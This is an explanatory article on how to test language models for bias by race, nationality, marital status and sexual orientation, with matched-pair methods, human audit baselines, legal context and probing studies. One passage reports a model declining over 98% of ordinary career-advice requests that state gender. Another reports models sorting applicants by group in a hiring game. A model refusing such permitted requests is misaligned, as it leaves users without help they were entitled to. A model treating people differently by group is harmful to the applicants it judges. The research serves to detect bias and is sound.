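# Testing language models for bias by race, nationality, marital status and sexual orientation

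## What counts as demographic bias in a model's output

Demographic bias occurs when a person's race, nationality, marital status or sexual orientation changes a large language model's answer, even though that fact has no bearing on the question. A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes text in reply to requests. Companies use these models to screen résumés, and people ask them for advice about loans, rents and salaries.

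A married woman applies to a bank, in her name alone, for a $20,000 car loan. She earns $58,000 a year, has held the same job for six years and missed one credit-card payment in 2023. The bank gives her file to a model and asks for a yes or a no. Someone then changes "married" to "divorced" in the file and asks again. An unbiased model gives the same answer both times. If it refuses both versions, it may be far too strict, but it is not biased by marital status.

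Marital status is the *attribute* here, a fact about a person's group membership. The *cue* is the wording in the prompt (the text the model receives) that signals the attribute. In this file the cue is the word "divorced", and in other tests it is a first name, a dialect or a mention of a husband. Two prompts that differ only in the cue form a *matched pair*. If the model approves one and refuses the other, the pair is *discordant*.

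One discordant pair proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. A tester therefore runs hundreds or thousands of pairs and calculates two numbers. Suppose that, out of n pairs, the model approves only the married applicant in b pairs and only the divorced applicant in c pairs. The *gap* is the difference between the two groups' approval rates, or 100 × (b − c) / n percentage points in favour of married applicants, since pairs with two approvals or two refusals cancel out. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs that are discordant in either direction, or 100 × (b + c) / n percent. With 1,000 pairs, b = 50 and c = 30, the gap is 2 points and the flip rate is 8%. With b = c = 40, the gap is zero but the flip rate is still 8%, so a report of the gap alone would miss the 80 pairs in which the decision changed along with one word.

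The loan file is an example of *third-person bias*, which affects the people a model is asked to judge. *First-person bias* affects the user, as when a man who mentions his husband gets different salary advice than a man who mentions his wife.

Either kind of bias can start in *pre-training*, when a model learns to predict text from a very large collection and absorbs the associations in it. *Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues warn that post-training suppresses openly discriminatory output but may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict.

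### Decisions and descriptions

A model can also treat groups differently when it isn't making a decision about anyone. For example, it might dwell on poverty in a short story about an engineer from Lagos and on talent in one about an engineer from Oslo. This difference may do harm even though nobody is denied a loan, but measuring it takes different tools. Researchers score such text for tone or toxicity, or they set multiple-choice questions in which one of the answers is a stereotype.

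There is little good evidence that a model that does well on tests of generated text will also decide fairly. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on twelve datasets, some about decisions and some about text, and converted every result to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means fairer. Meta's LLaMA 8B had the best score (0.78) on BOLD, a dataset for judging open-ended text, but came sixth (0.47) on accepting or rejecting job candidates. OpenAI's o4-mini tied for first on the job candidates (0.71) but scored 0.43 on BOLD. The comparison is rough, since the BOLD test covered gender while the hiring test covered gender and ethnicity, and the two tests use different measures. But the rankings differ enough that someone who plans to use a model for decisions should test its decisions.

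Mekky and colleagues also weight the results by how much harm a biased answer could do. Results for recruitment count three times as much as those for a general-purpose chatbot, which moves GPT-4.1 well down the ranking. They concede that the weights are a matter of judgement.

### When an attribute is relevant

A model's answer can properly change with a demographic attribute when that attribute is relevant to the question. Whether a traveller needs a visa depends on her nationality. US income tax depends on whether the taxpayer is married, so a model that ignored this would get the return wrong. But neither nationality nor marital status determines whether someone can keep accounts or drive a truck, so changing either one should not change a model's answer about those abilities.

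Bias is harder to identify when the attribute is a clue to something else that is relevant to the decision. For example, an employer may properly ask whether a candidate has the right to work in the country, and nationality is a clue to that. A test can avoid this problem by stating the missing fact in both files. If both files say that the candidate holds a work permit, nationality gives no further information about the right to work. For the same reason, the loan file above includes the applicant's own income and the fact that she is applying alone.

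A correlation between an attribute and an outcome is not enough to make the attribute relevant in a hiring test. Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker judges an individual by a group average, as a lender would if it rejected a divorced applicant because divorced borrowers defaulted slightly more often than married ones. They call it taste-based discrimination when the motive is dislike. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, point out that in hiring both usually mean treating people differently by a protected characteristic, which the Civil Rights Act prohibits whatever the motive. They add that courts would probably see an appeal to average productivity as a pretext. It would be odd to hold a model to a looser standard than a personnel manager.

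Before testing the model, it helps to write down the rule or fact that determines the right answer. If the rule names the demographic attribute being tested, the answers should differ, and the tester checks them against the rule. Otherwise, any systematic difference in the answers counts as bias.

### A changed answer and an unfair one

The statement that a model approves married applicants 2 points more often is descriptive, and anyone can check it by running the pairs again. Calling that gap unfair is a normative claim and needs a further premise. Tests of this kind rely on the premise, stated by Gaebler and colleagues, that otherwise identical people from different groups should receive similar decisions. Few people dispute this premise when the gap hurts a group that already fares badly, but people disagree about it when the gap helps that group.

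In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan found small gaps in favour of distinctively Black names in several recent models, and they argue that a hiring screener that favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. A white applicant who misses an interview because of his name has the same complaint that a Black applicant would have. Executive Order 14281, which the White House issued in April 2025, takes a similar position on the law in general. Equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes", in words that the law firm Orrick quotes in *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026).

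The opposing view is that a model's decision should be judged together with the other decisions a person faces. A Black applicant who gains a point from one model may have lost two or three with human recruiters elsewhere. The model's tilt in the applicant's favor then makes up part of that loss, and a rule that condemns tilts in both directions equally leaves the loss where it was. US credit law has long allowed something similar through special purpose credit programs, in which a lender sets out to serve people who have had less access to credit. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, defends such programs against a 2026 federal rule that restricts them.

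A lender that runs a credit program, though, designs it, decides whom it should serve and is accountable for the result. Nobody chose the gap in a language model's output or set its size, and the applicants it helps may not be the ones whom other employers turned away. Someone can therefore support deliberate remedies and still object to an accidental one. Whichever view is right, a tester should report both the size of the gap and the group it favours, because an absolute value hides the direction of the gap, which is what people disagree about.

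### The correspondence audit and its human baselines

Matched-pair testing long predates language models. In a *correspondence audit*, researchers send real decision-makers written applications from invented people, vary a cue such as the name, and count the replies. According to Gaebler and colleagues, social scientists and government agencies have used the method for at least fifty years to study hiring, housing and prosecutors' charging decisions.

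Other researchers sent pairs of actors to job interviews. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, list three weaknesses of that design: the actors always differ in more than race, they know the study's purpose and may act accordingly, and the expense keeps samples small. Sending résumés from fictitious applicants avoids these problems. In 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one of each pair a distinctively Black name.

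Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. The gap of 3.2 points is about what eight more years of work experience would have added. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black-sounding names.

The same data seem to show less bias when counted by advertisement, because 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone and so count as equal treatment. Overall, employers treated the two groups equally in 88% of cases, favoured white names in 8.4% and favoured Black names in 3.5%. Among the 220 advertisements that produced at least one callback, employers favoured white names in half, favoured Black names in about a fifth and treated the two groups equally in the rest. A test of a model can likewise miss a real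 preference if the files are so weak that the model refuses nearly all of them.

Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale from 2019 onward, sending more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names within 30 days. After adjusting for other details of the applications, they put the gap at 2.1 points in favour of white names. Gao and colleagues attribute a gap of 1.6 points to the same experiment, after adjustment for employer and occupation. A model with a 2-point gap looks worse than human recruiters if the benchmark is 1.6 points, but about level with them if it is 2.1.

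A gap in percentage points means little without the approval rate. The callback gaps were 3.2 points in the older experiment and 2.1 in the newer one, but the base rates were so different that white names brought 50% more callbacks in the older experiment and only 9% more in the newer one. Employers also varied widely around the average. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues could identify 23 firms as discriminating while keeping the expected share of false accusations to 5%.

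These experiments offer little evidence about the other three attributes. Neither varied nationality or marital status. Kline and colleagues listed an LGBTQ school club on some résumés and found a penalty of about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The penalty was 1.6 points for White applicants and zero for Black applicants, but fewer than a tenth of the résumés listed the club, so this difference deserves caution.

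A tester can give a model the same résumé twice, changing only the name, and compare the two outputs directly. In human audits, an employer who received such a pair would become suspicious, so the economists compared averages across résumés that differed in many random details.

### What the law protects

In US employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Supreme Court held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that it also covers sexual orientation, but Title VII does not name marital status. In credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers marital status, race and national origin. According to the Federal Register (2026), the Fair Housing Act covers race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin and "familial status", which means having children in the household, whether or not a person is married. The Act does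 not name sexual orientation. "National origin" refers to where a person or their ancestors came from, so it overlaps with nationality but does not cover citizenship as such. In the European Union, one directive of 2000 bars discrimination by racial or ethnic origin at work and in access to goods and services, including housing, and another bars discrimination by sexual orientation at work. Neither names marital status, and both exclude nationality, though free-movement law protects EU citizens who work in another member state.

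These laws forbid *disparate treatment*, which is treating someone differently because of the attribute. A matched pair measures this. *Disparate impact* is a separate claim that a practice excludes one group more than another without sufficient justification, even though it never mentions the attribute. An auditor tests for it by comparing selection rates among real applicants. Under the "four-fifths" rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio of 80% or lower between two groups' rates is a warning sign. The callback rates in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment give a ratio of 67%. Those in Kline and colleagues' experiment give 92%, which passes, even though random assignment shows that Black applicants lost interviews because of their names.

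The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. A model that is given no names will pass any test that swaps names, even if its selection rates differ between groups. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from real applications for teaching jobs, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed, and models could still infer race and gender from the remaining text.

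Federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact since the executive order of April 2025. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed it from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that governs federally funded programs, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped it from credit regulation in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group sued over that rule on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The housing department proposed a similar repeal in January 2026. It was still a proposal in late April, when Lehman's *What HUD’s Disparate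 Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026) described its likely effects.

A statute still applies after a regulation issued under it is repealed. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, as NCSHA, the association of state housing finance agencies, notes. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they will keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). In hiring, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers.

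The EU's AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk and requires conformity assessments and continued monitoring for them, as Gao and colleagues note. The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to sixteen months, so anyone planning a European deployment will need to check the current start date.

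## How a demographic attribute reaches the answer

A matched pair can prove that a cue changed an answer, because nothing else in the prompt differs, but it can't show how the cue changed it. A tester needs some idea of how, since a model may infer an applicant's race without being told it, and may act on race even if it declines to discuss it.

### From the prompt to the next word

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At each position, a layer combines the list with those at earlier positions and adds the result to the list. Researchers call these numbers the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model converts them into a score for every possible next token.

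The model can't skip the word "divorced" in a loan file. The word changes the activations at its own position, later positions draw on those activations, and the scores for "yes" and "no" come out slightly different. Training can make the difference very small, but nothing in the model's design forces it to zero.

The cue is more likely to change a decision that was already close. Let z be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the cue lowers z by 0.2. A borderline file with z = 0 drops from a 50% chance of approval to 45%, while a strong file with z = 4 drops only from 98.2% to 97.8%. A test made up of clear cases will therefore show almost no effect, even if the cue lowers z by the same amount in every case.

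### Inferring race from a name

Many prompts never state the attribute, so the model has to infer it. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested how well three models infer race or ethnicity from a person's full name and country. They asked the models to categorize 19,998 North Carolina voters whose registration records include self-reported race, and scored the answers for the 17,998 who had described themselves as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. A model that always answered "white" would have been right for 28% of these voters.

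Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 91% of these voters, and 79% of its labels were correct. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, labelled 96%, and 74% of its labels were correct. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half the voters, but 89% of its labels were correct. It refused to answer for 21% and answered "Unknown" for most of the others it didn't label.

Those refusals are weak evidence that Haiku can't infer race from names, because whether it answered also depended on the request. One rewording made it refuse 99% of names, and adding the voter's county cut the share it labelled from 54% to 31%, even though the county makes race easier to guess. Haiku was also right about only 67% of the Black voters it did label. Many Black Americans have names that are also common among white Americans, so the distinctive names testers tend to use signal race more strongly than many real applicants'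 names do.

Pipal and colleagues asked for race directly. An employer who submits a résumé doesn't, and a model might not infer race unless asked. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, tested whether models infer such attributes without being asked. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict an attribute from a weighted sum of the model's activations. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, with "Black" towards one end and "white" towards the other.

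The researchers trained the probes on 2,500 invented messages in which users stated their own race, gender and class. Each message also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour, so that the probes would learn to pick out the user's own attributes. Then they gave four open models messages in which the user disclosed only a name. In Magistral, a French model, the probe could tell surnames common among Black Americans from surnames common among white Americans, even though nobody had asked the model about race. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 98% of the time.

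Cues other than names also work. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also had users mention foods, sports, vehicles and music, and compared the probes' readings with a survey in which 398 Americans placed the same items on scales of race, gender and class. For race and gender, the readings from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS put about 80% of pairs of items in the same order as the survey.

Probing a model's activations is a better way to learn what it has inferred than asking it. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) found that models reported their impressions inconsistently, while probes recovered those impressions from the activations more consistently. The impressions also predicted the quality of the replies and how much the models hedged.

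### From an internal estimate to the reply

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not use it. To find out, researchers add or subtract the direction that the probe found from the model's activations while it is writing, and see whether the output changes. This is called *steering*. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked models to guess where a user's parents came from, steering along the race direction moved the guess from Nigeria towards France or back. The representation therefore affects at least one kind of output, though the question was itself about origins.

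In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found similar directions for the user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several open chatbots. They report on the accompanying 2025 poster that editing the model's representation of the user dramatically changed its output for the same request.

*What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, followed this up by measuring which details of a message change the estimates. It ran 520 pairs of messages, with a single difference within each pair, through Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. Adding one emoji switched the gender estimate in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Adding a word like "cheapest" or "five-star" switched the estimate of socioeconomic status in 27%. Probes retrained on three other open models showed much the same pattern.

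In one demonstration in the post, a user asks how to stay calm during turbulence on a long flight. When an emoji was added, the gender estimate switched to female, and the reply offered more reassurance and talked more about anxiety. With the emoji still in place, steering the estimate back to male made the talk of anxiety go away. This is the right kind of experiment for testing whether the estimate affects the advice, but it is a single example.

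In a later experiment by the same author, steering three small models towards a higher estimate of the user's socioeconomic status raised the salaries they recommended by 141%. This shows that the estimate affects the advice, but the figure does not reliably measure the effect in ordinary use, because steering can push activations further than a real message would.

In larger commercial models, the model's estimate of a user seems to affect its answers less. The author talked to Gemini 3.1 Pro as two users, one who mentioned Aspen and boarding school and one who worked double shifts and had trouble heating an apartment. Gemini later estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000, but its earlier salary advice to them had been about $147,500 and $145,000. Because a roughly tenfold difference in the estimates can accompany a difference of only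 about 2% in the answers, a probe can't replace a test of the model's decisions.

None of these experiments traces a name's effect through the race direction to a decision about a job or a loan. That path is inferred from three findings: names activate the race direction, steering along that direction changes some outputs, and names change some decisions in matched-pair tests. The inference is reasonable, but a name could also affect decisions in another way, for instance by changing the model's estimate of the person's class.

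The evidence is thinner still for the other attributes. *What Kind of User Are You* dropped its non-binary category partly because its data and classifiers confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation. In *What gives you away*, the probe gave a neutral question a 0.94 probability of coming from a man. "My wife and I" scored 0.95 and "My husband and I" scored 0.97, although one would expect mentioning a husband to lower the probability. The author puts little weight on the order of these scores, since each comes from a single phrase. Still, a tester who uses "my husband" as a cue shouldn't assume that a small model infers from it what a human reader would.

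### Associations from pre-training text

A model's inference that an applicant is probably Black affects its answer only if the model associates other things with being Black. Those associations most likely come from pre-training. Some of the clearest evidence concerns gender and comes from OLMo, a model whose training text is public. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimated how often that text presents the people in each occupation as women, and found a correlation of 0.80 with the gender that OLMo inferred when a user named the occupation. They note that this doesn't establish causation. Testing for causation would require changing the text and retraining the model.

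In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues measured associations in eight finished models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 looked unbiased on the usual benchmarks. For 98% of the questions that gave too little information to single out one person, it correctly answered that there was no way to tell.

Their *word-association test* approaches the matter indirectly. It adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. In the version for race, the model receives a shuffled list of pleasant and unpleasant words and must write either "black" or "white" next to each. The score is

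score = (share of unpleasant words paired with "black") + (share of pleasant words paired with "white") − 1

Random pairing gives a score of about 0, and complete agreement with the stereotype gives 1. In the example Bai and colleagues print, GPT-4 scored 1 because it paired all eight unpleasant words with "black" and all eight pleasant ones with "white".

Overall, the eight models showed a bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Race produced the strongest effects, mostly when the prompt used the word "black". The bias was smaller for African and Arab names and absent for Asian and Hispanic ones. By contrast, the models associated gay people with positive words. None of the 21 stereotypes concerned marital status or nationality.

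Bai and colleagues added a *relative decision test* to check whether the model's associations carry over into its decisions. The model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each to one of two roles. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial job. Most of the other stereotypes also showed up in decisions, as did the tilt in favour of gay candidates, although the effects were weaker than in the word lists. Because the model can't give both people the better job, a tilt too small to change a yes-or-no decision about a single candidate can still determine who gets it.

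Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but later ones show similar associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word-association test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without a chain of thought (reasoning that the model writes out before it answers).

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
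|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. For Claude, only the reasoning setting changed. A tester should use the same reasoning setting as the deployed system, since results may not hold under a different one.

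Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured the length of a model's reasoning instead of examining its answer. They gave the model a sorting rule, such as grouping European American names with pleasant words and African American names with unpleasant ones, and then a name to sort. In the other condition they reversed the rule. The instruction determines the correct answer in both conditions, so longer reasoning under one rule suggests that the rule conflicts with an association the model has learned.

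Across ten tests, three of them about race, OpenAI's o3-mini used an average of 53% more reasoning tokens when the rule went against the usual association. Three other models showed the same pattern in at least two of the three race tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead reasoned longer when the rule matched the racial stereotype. 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against the association, while 84% of Claude's came when the rule agreed with it.

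This result is consistent with learned associations, but it is weak evidence of discrimination, because the models weren't judging anyone and o3-mini showed the same slowdown for flowers and insects. Claude's reasoning also mentioned the Implicit Association Test by its initials more than 1,600 times, so some of its behaviour may come from recognising a famous test.

### What post-training changes

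All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested had gone through post-training, so the results can't show which stage of training produced a given bias. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, could separate the stages because Meta publishes Llama 3 both before and after post-training. Some of their 9,232 prompts asked directly whether the model agreed that "black" goes with negative words, guilt or weapons. Others asked it to pair the words itself. The table gives their results for Llama 3 70B.

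| Response | Before post-training | After post-training | Without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the stereotype when asked directly | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative item | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the stated bias but made the word pairing much more lopsided. However, when the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the figure after post-training was 38.5%, below the 50% expected from chance, so the bias ran against the white names. This reversal would fit the small gaps in favour of Black names that Gao and colleagues found in recent hiring tests.

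Sun and colleagues argue that the difference depends on whether the model treats the words as being about race. They took the activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts and inserted them into a question about whether a blank referred to race or color. In the smaller Llama 3 8B after post-training, these activations pushed the answer towards color, while activations taken from names pushed it strongly towards race. Before post-training, the model's answers leaned very slightly towards race in every case.

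Sun and colleagues then replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white", and the share of biased pairings fell from 97% to 71%. The replacement worked best in the early layers. This is causal evidence, in one small model, that representing race early on reduces the bias. They hypothesize that a representation of race triggers the safeguards that post-training installed, and that these stay inactive without it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it changed how the model represented race but didn't isolate the safeguards.

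Some of the 91% may come from the model reading "black" as a color. English speakers associate black with gloom, as in "a black mood", and revolvers are often black. If that is how the model reads the word, pairing it with "tragic" or "revolver" may be weak evidence of how the model would treat a Black applicant. The results with names deserve more weight because résumés contain names.

Apsel and Jones's work also suggests that models handle social content differently from other content. They tested neutral words that often appear near negative or positive ones, such as "cause" near "damage" and "restore" near "peace". Reasoning didn't reduce these associations as it had reduced the social ones in GPT and Claude. One explanation is that reasoning lets models apply caution they learned in post-training, but Apsel and Jones didn't compare models before and after post-training, so this is also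 an inference.

A model's caution about a demographic attribute can depend on how openly the prompt states it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. They then replaced the stated gender with the user's favourite sports, presented as if the chatbot had remembered them from an earlier conversation. Given a choice between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female occupation, GPT-5 recommended the male one in 82.7% of cases when the sports were associated with men and in 62.5% when they were associated with women. A test that only stated the user's gender outright would have recorded mostly refusals and missed this gap of about 20 percentage points.

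### New biases from chance feedback

A model can also form a bias about invented groups in the middle of a task. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Princeton and the University of Chicago, gave models a hiring game that psychologists had earlier run with people. They told each model that it was advising the mayor of a town whose residents came from four villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a vacancy, such as doctor or janitor, and one new applicant from each village. It picked one applicant, learned whether the hire worked out, and earned a point if it did. The model didn't know that, in the main version, all applicants had the same 90% chance of success in every job.

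In *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026), the models sorted villages into different kinds of work, most of them more sharply than human players had. The jobs each village ended up with varied between runs about as much as they did for human players, which suggests that early luck caused the sorting, not the sound of the names. Newer and larger models sorted more, and OpenAI's o3 sorted the most of the 15 models.

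Luck can produce this sorting. The vacancies fall into four kinds, so each kind comes up about ten times. If a player hires from the same village after a success and tries another after a failure, one village fills all ten vacancies of a kind when the first nine hires succeed. With a 90% success rate, the chance of that is 0.9^9, or 39%. With a 10% success rate, it is one in a billion. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, sorting fell, although most models still sorted more than random hiring would. This is causal evidence that the feedback affects sorting.

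Many readers will object that the game leaves the model no sensible alternative to looking for a pattern by village. The model knows nothing else about an applicant, is told that jobs may need different skills, and earns points for good hires. Looking for a pattern also doesn't lower its average score, because every strategy earns 36 points on average when all applicants are equally good. On this view, the models did the task they were given, and calling the result prejudice is an exaggeration.

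Wu and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second game, in which the model placed refugees from four ethnic groups in Canadian cities and the researchers added facts about each person. When the prompt included age and education, most models came close to random placement by ethnic group. Irrelevant facts such as hair color and tattoo shape reduced the sorting less. The objection is therefore largely right about the size of the effect, which shrinks when the model has more useful information, but Gemini and Claude still sorted by ethnic group when given both age and education.

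Asking the models to be fair helped only sometimes. When the mayor instead offered a bonus for hiring from different villages, almost every model except Gemini spread the jobs more evenly than random hiring would have. This supports the view that the models were trying to earn points, but an employer who rewards an AI agent only for successful hires would create much the same incentive.

An agent that keeps a record of past hires can develop a bias from how those hires turned out, while a screener that reads each résumé in a fresh conversation and never learns the outcome can't. Testing matched pairs one prompt at a time won't reveal this bias. Newer models generally do better on single-prompt bias benchmarks, but in the hiring game Claude 4 Sonnet's sorting score was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku.

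## Choosing how to signal the attribute

A tester has to include a cue in the prompt to indicate which group a person belongs to, and the choice of cue can determine the result. The same model, asked the same legal question, can favour Black users with one cue and white users with another.

### Five kinds of cue

A *plain statement*, such as "the applicant is a Black woman" or "marital status: divorced", is hard to misread. It works for every attribute and changes little else in the prompt. But few job applicants state their race or sexual orientation on a résumé, and an explicit label may make the model more cautious than it would be in ordinary use.

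A *name* is the usual cue in hiring tests, because a real employer sees one on every résumé and because changing it alters only a word or two. Using names also allows comparison with audits of human employers, which used them. But a name suggests age, class and religion as well as race, and a model may not associate it with the group the tester intended.

A person's *dialect*, or *accent* in speech, is present in everything they write or say, even when they disclose nothing about themselves. Testing it requires rewriting the whole prompt, so the two versions also differ in grammar and formality.

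An *earlier conversation* is a realistic cue for a chatbot that remembers its users, but it is the hardest cue to control because two people's chat histories differ in topic, length and mood.

A *biographical detail*, such as a club, a place of worship or a mention of a husband, can signal almost any attribute, but it also conveys other information. An LGBTQ club on a résumé shows that the applicant gives time to a club, so the other version of the résumé needs a comparable one.

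### Names for race, stated facts for the rest

Researchers can compile usable lists of names that signal race because naming customs differ between groups and some public records, such as North Carolina's voter rolls, give both a person's name and race. In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) took names from three published lists and kept the 50 most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender.

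A list of names chosen to signal race may also signal other attributes, so it is worth reading the list before using it. The white men's names on one list include Avrohom, Yitzchok and Kacper, and those on another include Shlomo, Stavros and Gunther. These names suggest a religion or a European country of origin as much as a race. The first list's Black names include Mamadou and Fatou, which are common in West Africa, so a test that compares Mamadou with Tucker measures some mixture of race and nationality.

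First names don't signal marital status or sexual orientation, because parents choose them long before anyone knows either. The title "Mrs" signals that a woman is married, but "Mr" is used for married and unmarried men alike. A partner's name can signal sexual orientation, but a man who writes "my husband, Daniel" also discloses that he is married and perhaps that his household has a second income, so the other version should mention a wife rather than omit the partner. Stating marital status directly is clearest, but "divorced" suggests an older person than "single" does, and possibly one who pays maintenance. Stating age, income and dependants in both versions removes most of that difference.

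Swapping "husband" for "wife" changes the partner's gender along with the user's apparent orientation. A tester can separate the two by running four versions instead of two. Let r(man, husband) be the rate of favourable answers to men who mention a husband, and so on. Then

orientation effect = ½ × {[r(man, husband) − r(man, wife)] + [r(woman, wife) − r(woman, husband)]}

The user's gender is constant within each square bracket. If the word "husband" changes the rate by the same amount for everyone, the first bracket adds that amount and the second subtracts it, so it cancels out.

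A name is a poor signal of nationality, since an American citizen may well be called Mamadou. Stating the person's citizenship, and that they have the right to work, isolates nationality better.

### Four cues, one set of questions

Most tests signal race with a single cue and treat the result as the model's racial bias. Tonneau and colleagues checked whether one cue is enough to support that conclusion. They began with 501 questions asking for medical, salary or legal advice and expanded them to 14,440 by varying details such as the city. The model had to reply with yes, no or a dollar figure.

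Tonneau and colleagues then signalled that the user was Black or white in four ways. Some prompts began with a note giving the user's first name, others with a note such as "User is a Black male", and others with an earlier conversation by a real Black or white American. The fourth cue was dialect. They used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to translate the questions into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and a native speaker checked the translations. For instance, "I have had" became "I done had". The white comparison was the original question in standard English. In all, they analysed 14.8 million prompts across Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

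If all four cues measure the same thing, the results should pass two checks that psychologists apply to new measures. *Convergent validity* means that different measures of the same thing agree. *Discriminant validity* means that a measure gives different results for different things.

To apply these checks, the researchers calculated how much each cue shifted the answer to each question, compared with the answer without a cue. They then correlated the shifts across questions. A correlation of 1 means two cues raise and lower the answers to the same questions in proportion, and 0 means their effects are unrelated.

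| Comparison | Average correlation of the shifts |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, names and plain statements | 0.84 |
| Same race, earlier conversation and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Black users, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same race, different kinds of cue overall | 0.66 |
| Black and white users, same kind of cue | 0.98 |

The 0.66 is too low for convergent validity and the 0.98 too high for discriminant validity. The answers depended more on how the prompt signalled race than on which race it signalled. Much of a name's effect seems to come from adding a note with a name in it, whichever name that is.

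But a correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out a gap between groups. Suppose Black names raise the recommended salary by $1,000, $3,000 and $5,000 on three questions, and white names raise it by $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000. The shifts correlate perfectly, yet users with white names get $1,000 more every time. The correlations also depend on how many answers went into each average. A name shift averages over a hundred names per race, while a dialect shift uses one translation, so random variation probably lowers the dialect correlation. Because all the shifts are measured from the same no-cue answers, a chance error in those answers raises every correlation.

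The gaps themselves are stronger evidence. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, one cue showed better outcomes for Black users while another showed better outcomes for white users, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. If we take the direction most cues agreed on as correct, a test with only one cue would have got it wrong about a third of the time. Most of the gaps were small, and with this many prompts even a tiny difference can be statistically clear, but testers of current models should expect small gaps.

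One reason for the disagreement is that the models didn't recognise all the cues. Asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of Black users from a plain statement, but only 10% from dialect and less than 1% from earlier conversations. From names, it identified 36% with one list and 9% with another. In seven of the nine combinations, the model's guess also predicted its advice better than the race the researchers had meant to signal did.

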